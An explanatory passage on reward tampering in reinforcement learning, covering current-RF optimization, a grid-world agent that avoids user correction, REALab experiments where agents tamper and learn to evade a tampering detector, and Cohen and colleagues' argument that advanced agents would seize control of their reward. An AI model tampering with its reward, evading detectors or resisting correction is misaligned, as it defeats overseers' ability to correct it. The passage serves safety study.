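Suppose the counter jams and misses a parcel. The new training example pairs a correctly shelved parcel with a reward of 0, which contradicts the task model and fits the signal model. No reading can contradict the signal model, because it predicts the readings themselves. So the unusual cases that could distinguish the two models support the wrong model, the one that predicts the signal.

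A label from another source can help. If a person inspects the shelf and enters a score that differs from the counter's, the signal model no longer fits the data. But a model that predicts whatever the person enters would still fit all the data, and planning with it would favour actions that influence the person.

For the ambiguity to affect its choice, the robot also needs a dynamics model that can predict what altering the counter would do. If the model's latent state leaves the counter out, the planner can't compare this action with others. A more capable model that tracks the counter makes that comparison possible.

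### Scoring the future with today's reward function

The agent might instead alter the program that computes its reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse when it would have a reason to do so. Write R(S; Θ) for the reward that a function with parameters Θ gives to state S. At time k, a planner can score a future in either of two ways:

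- with the function in force at each future step: Σ R(S_t; Θ_t)
- with the function in force now: Σ R(S_t; Θ_k)

Suppose the robot could rewrite its reward function so that every state earned 10. A planner that scores this plan with the future function gets 0, 10 and 10, so it has a reason to rewrite the function. A planner that uses the present function has no such reason, because no parcel reaches a shelf and the plan earns 0, 0 and 0.

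In 2007, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that programs that can change their own code should score possible futures with their present reward function. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF (reward function) optimization. Planners such as ReQueST's already work roughly this way, since they score every imagined step with their current reward model and don't predict how later training will change it.

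Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, in which an arrow runs from each quantity to those it can affect. If no path leads from an action through the future reward function to the rewards the agent maximizes, this proves that the agent can't gain by changing that function. Finding such a path shows only that the agent may have an incentive to change it.

### A correction that the agent avoids

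Because the agent scores outcomes with its present reward function, it may give a low score to what it would pursue if that function later changed. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds to a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the function if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change it directly. The table shows what an optimal agent of each kind would do.

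| How the agent scores its plans | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| With whatever function is in force at each future step | Changes the function to reward both, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| With the present function, predicting how a change would alter its own later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| With the present function, as if that function would also guide all its later actions | Doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds |

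Everitt and colleagues derived these results by reasoning about optimal agents and did not train any.

The agent in the middle row protects a wrong reward function because the correction would lead it to collect diamonds later. Protecting the function is useful if it is right and someone might damage it by accident, but harmful if it needs correcting. The agent in the last row has no incentive to protect the function or to change it, even to correct it, so it would keep collecting rocks if the user stood off its route.

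The proof for the last agent assumes that the reward function affects the environment only through the agent's actions, and that the reward depends on the state of the environment and not on which reward function is in use. The proof for the agent in the middle row also assumes that the reward function carries no information about how the environment will behave. These assumptions can fail if, for example, other agents can inspect an agent's reward function, because the agent might then change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

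Another design treats the intended reward function as unknown and the user's feedback as evidence about it. In the grid world, such an agent goes to the user at once. But the designer has to specify in advance how feedback relates to the intended function, and can't check this against any data because nobody observes the intended rewards directly. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent that wants more information can cause trouble, for instance by forcefully interrogating the user.

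### When the present reward model is the signal model

Scoring plans with the robot's present reward model doesn't resolve the ambiguity about the counter. If the robot has learned the signal model, then the signal model is its present reward model, and it predicts rewards of 0, 10 and 10 for altering the counter. The reward model stays the same throughout the plan, and only the counter it reads changes.

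Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, tampering with the input of the reward function. One remedy, which they take from Bill Hibbard, is to compute the reward from the agent's belief about the state instead of from the latest observation. A robot that has just altered the counter has good reason to believe the shelves are still empty, so a reward function that interprets this belief correctly gives it no reward.

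The latent states of Dreamer and MuZero are similar to such beliefs because they summarize what the agent has observed. But a latent state can describe both the shelves and the counter, so a reward model trained on the counter's readings can still learn to respond to the counter. The remedy therefore works only if the reward function already depends on the right part of the belief. Everitt and colleagues say that their methods leave open how to specify a good reward function.

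### REALab: agents that can change their feedback

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated three-dimensional world built at DeepMind to test for tampering. Agents collect apples and receive feedback only through movable blocks, as in the ReQueST experiment described earlier. Experimenters use the true reward only to evaluate the agent. The setup lets them measure tampering directly, as the difference between the feedback sent and the feedback received.

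The numerical results come from a companion paper, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020). Its task had small apples worth 1 and a large apple worth 10 behind a locked door. An episode counted as tampering if the received feedback was ever wrong by more than 10.

| Feedback used in training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
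|---|---|---|
| True reward through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |
| Reward through the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Reward through the blocks, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Rating of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Rating of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent in the top row gained nothing from moving the blocks, so its 6% is the rate at which agents disturb blocks by accident. The agent that received its reward through the blocks mostly ignored the apples.

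The detector was a neural network trained on examples of tampering. It caught every episode with tampering by an ordinary agent it hadn't seen before. But an agent trained against it learned to tamper undetected in 46% of episodes. As with several of the reward models described earlier, optimization found behaviour the detector didn't recognize.

In the last two rows, the agent receives a rating of how good an action is, including its long-term consequences. It maximizes only the next rating, so it has no reason to prepare for tampering later. But when the rating was for the action taken, the agent still tampered if its route to the apples happened to pass the blocks.

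Drawing the rated action independently of the action taken removes this remaining incentive. Suppose shelving a parcel deserves a rating of 1 and altering the signal deserves 0, but altering adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next. If the agent gets ratings for the action it takes, altering receives 10 and shelving receives 1. Suppose instead that the agent takes each action half the time and asks for a rating of an independently drawn action. The extra 10 then arrives half the time whichever action it asks about, so shelving averages 1 + 5 = 6 and altering averages 0 + 5 = 5. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average policy update is then the same as with unaltered ratings, provided that tampering shifts all ratings equally.

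That condition excludes many realistic cases, such as persuading a supervisor to approve of one particular action. The ratings also came from a network trained on the secure true reward, and this network is more reliable than most people would be. Each result is an average of two training runs.

None of these agents planned with a learned reward model, so the experiments don't test current-RF optimization. Kumar and colleagues explain that the method would require sending much more information than the blocks can carry, since they hold only one number. They also had to adjust how close the blocks were to the apples, because when the blocks were too far away, agents never explored enough to discover that tampering was possible.

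### The argument that advanced agents would intervene

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) extends the ambiguity to an idealized agent far more capable than those in REALab. In the podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* (Hear This Idea), Cohen describes a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. Even with this perfect measure, the agent can hypothesize either that its reward depends on the number the box displays or that it depends on the number the camera sees.

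The conclusion that the agent would intervene depends on several assumptions.

1. **The agent considers the signal hypothesis.** This requires a detailed model of how its reward reaches it. A reward model that has only learned to recognize apples contains no such hypothesis, but an agent that models the world as well as people do could form it.
2. **The agent plans under uncertainty and values information.** It will give up some reward now to find out which hypothesis is right, if the answer is likely to be worth more later.
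3. **The agent doesn't begin with an overwhelming preference for the task hypothesis.** If it gave the signal hypothesis no probability at all, it would have no reason to test it.
4. **A test costs little under either hypothesis.** The agent only has to make the two numbers differ for a moment and see which one its reward follows. The reward will follow the camera, because that is what delivers it.
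5. **Some available actions can secure the signal.** Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a summary of the paper, notes that this doesn't hold for a program with restricted actions, but that internet access could make many complex actions possible.
6. **People can't stop the agent.** If intervention is possible, the argument assumes that a sufficiently advanced agent would win a contest with people who try to prevent it.

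The warehouse example shows how the second, third and fourth assumptions work together. Over 100 steps, shelving parcels earns 100 under either model. Suppose the robot tests the signal model by altering the counter, and goes back to shelving if no extra reward arrives. If the task model is right, the robot loses two steps of shelving, or 2 units of reward. If the signal model is right, it earns 990, which is 890 more than shelving would earn. The test is worthwhile once the signal model's probability exceeds 2/892, or about 0.2%. Over three steps, the probability had to exceed 15%. So a mild preference for the task model doesn't stop a planner with a long horizon from altering the counter, unless the test could have serious consequences, such as people shutting the robot down.

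Cohen and his co-authors argue in a Startup Daily article that the agent would never stop trying to raise the probability that the camera sees a 1. More energy could always reduce the remaining risk of damage to the camera, so the agent would compete with people for all usable energy. Their conclusion assumes that the agent could gain that much power and defeat people in direct competition.

The claim that no observation can refute the signal hypothesis follows from how the reward reaches the agent. The predictions about advanced agents are conjecture, because nobody has built an agent that meets the assumptions. The paper also discusses possible ways to avoid the predicted outcomes even with such an agent, along with its authors' concerns about each. These approaches include limiting how far ahead the agent plans, having it imitate people, making it averse to risk and inferring the goal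 from people's behaviour.

### Does reward become the goal?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) disputes a common premise of such arguments, that training an agent with reward makes reward its goal. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. To qualify, an agent trained to eat pizza would have to prefer getting the reward without pizza to eating pizza without the reward.

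Turner argues that reward changes a network during training, but that these changes need not make the network seek reward. For example, if the warehouse robot trains with REINFORCE and never alters the counter during training, no update makes altering it more likely. The robot may learn to shelve parcels without representing the counter or the reward.

REALab supports part of this argument, since agents that never reached the blocks during training didn't learn to tamper. But when the blocks were nearby, ordinary training produced tampering in most episodes, so an agent can tamper without a sophisticated theory of its reward. The agents may only have learned a habit of moving blocks, so the result doesn't show that they represented reward as a goal. Turner's definition depends on what an agent chooses rather than what it represents.

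In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from experience without a model of the environment. A planner with a learned reward model, by contrast, scores actions it has never taken, so it can choose to alter the counter without having succeeded at it before. Such an agent is programmed to maximize predicted reward and doesn't have to learn to do so in training.

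Predicted reward is not the same as received reward. By Turner's pizza test, a planner with the signal model is a reward optimizer, but a planner with the task model is not, because it would shelve parcels even if the counter were switched off. Both planners run the same search, so we can't tell whether an agent will pursue the task or the reward signal just from knowing that it maximizes a learned reward model.

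Steven Byrnes writes in *Reward Function Design* that an agent with a learned critic judges its far-sighted plans with that critic, not the true reward function. (He calls the critic both a "value function" and a "reward model".) Training tends to make the critic approximate the true reward, but the two diverge in unfamiliar situations, which inventive plans are likely to reach. On this account, a planner could end up pursuing the task, the reward signal or some accidental feature that accompanied both in training.

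Agents that combine planning with a policy network fall between these cases. Dreamer's policy can learn to tamper from imagined rollouts alone if the dynamics model predicts the altered signal and the reward model gives it a high reward. MuZero's search could fail to explore tampering if its policy network assigns it a low probability, even if its reward model would give it a high reward.

Whether a planner keeps learning after deployment can also affect which model it ends up with. *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, points out that an agent whose training has ended only optimizes its actions, while a continual learner also keeps learning from feedback. A planner with a fixed task model would keep shelving parcels after someone altered the counter. If its reward model kept training on the counter's readings, it would learn the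 signal model after the change.

Other writers dispute how widely Turner's claim applies. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the same forum, cites the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The question asks for proofs or experiments that would show when this is true. A direct test would give a planner recordings in which the task and the signal always agree, let it alter the signal, and see which it pursues. The ReQueST experiment with blocks comes close, but people had marked the blocks as dangerous.
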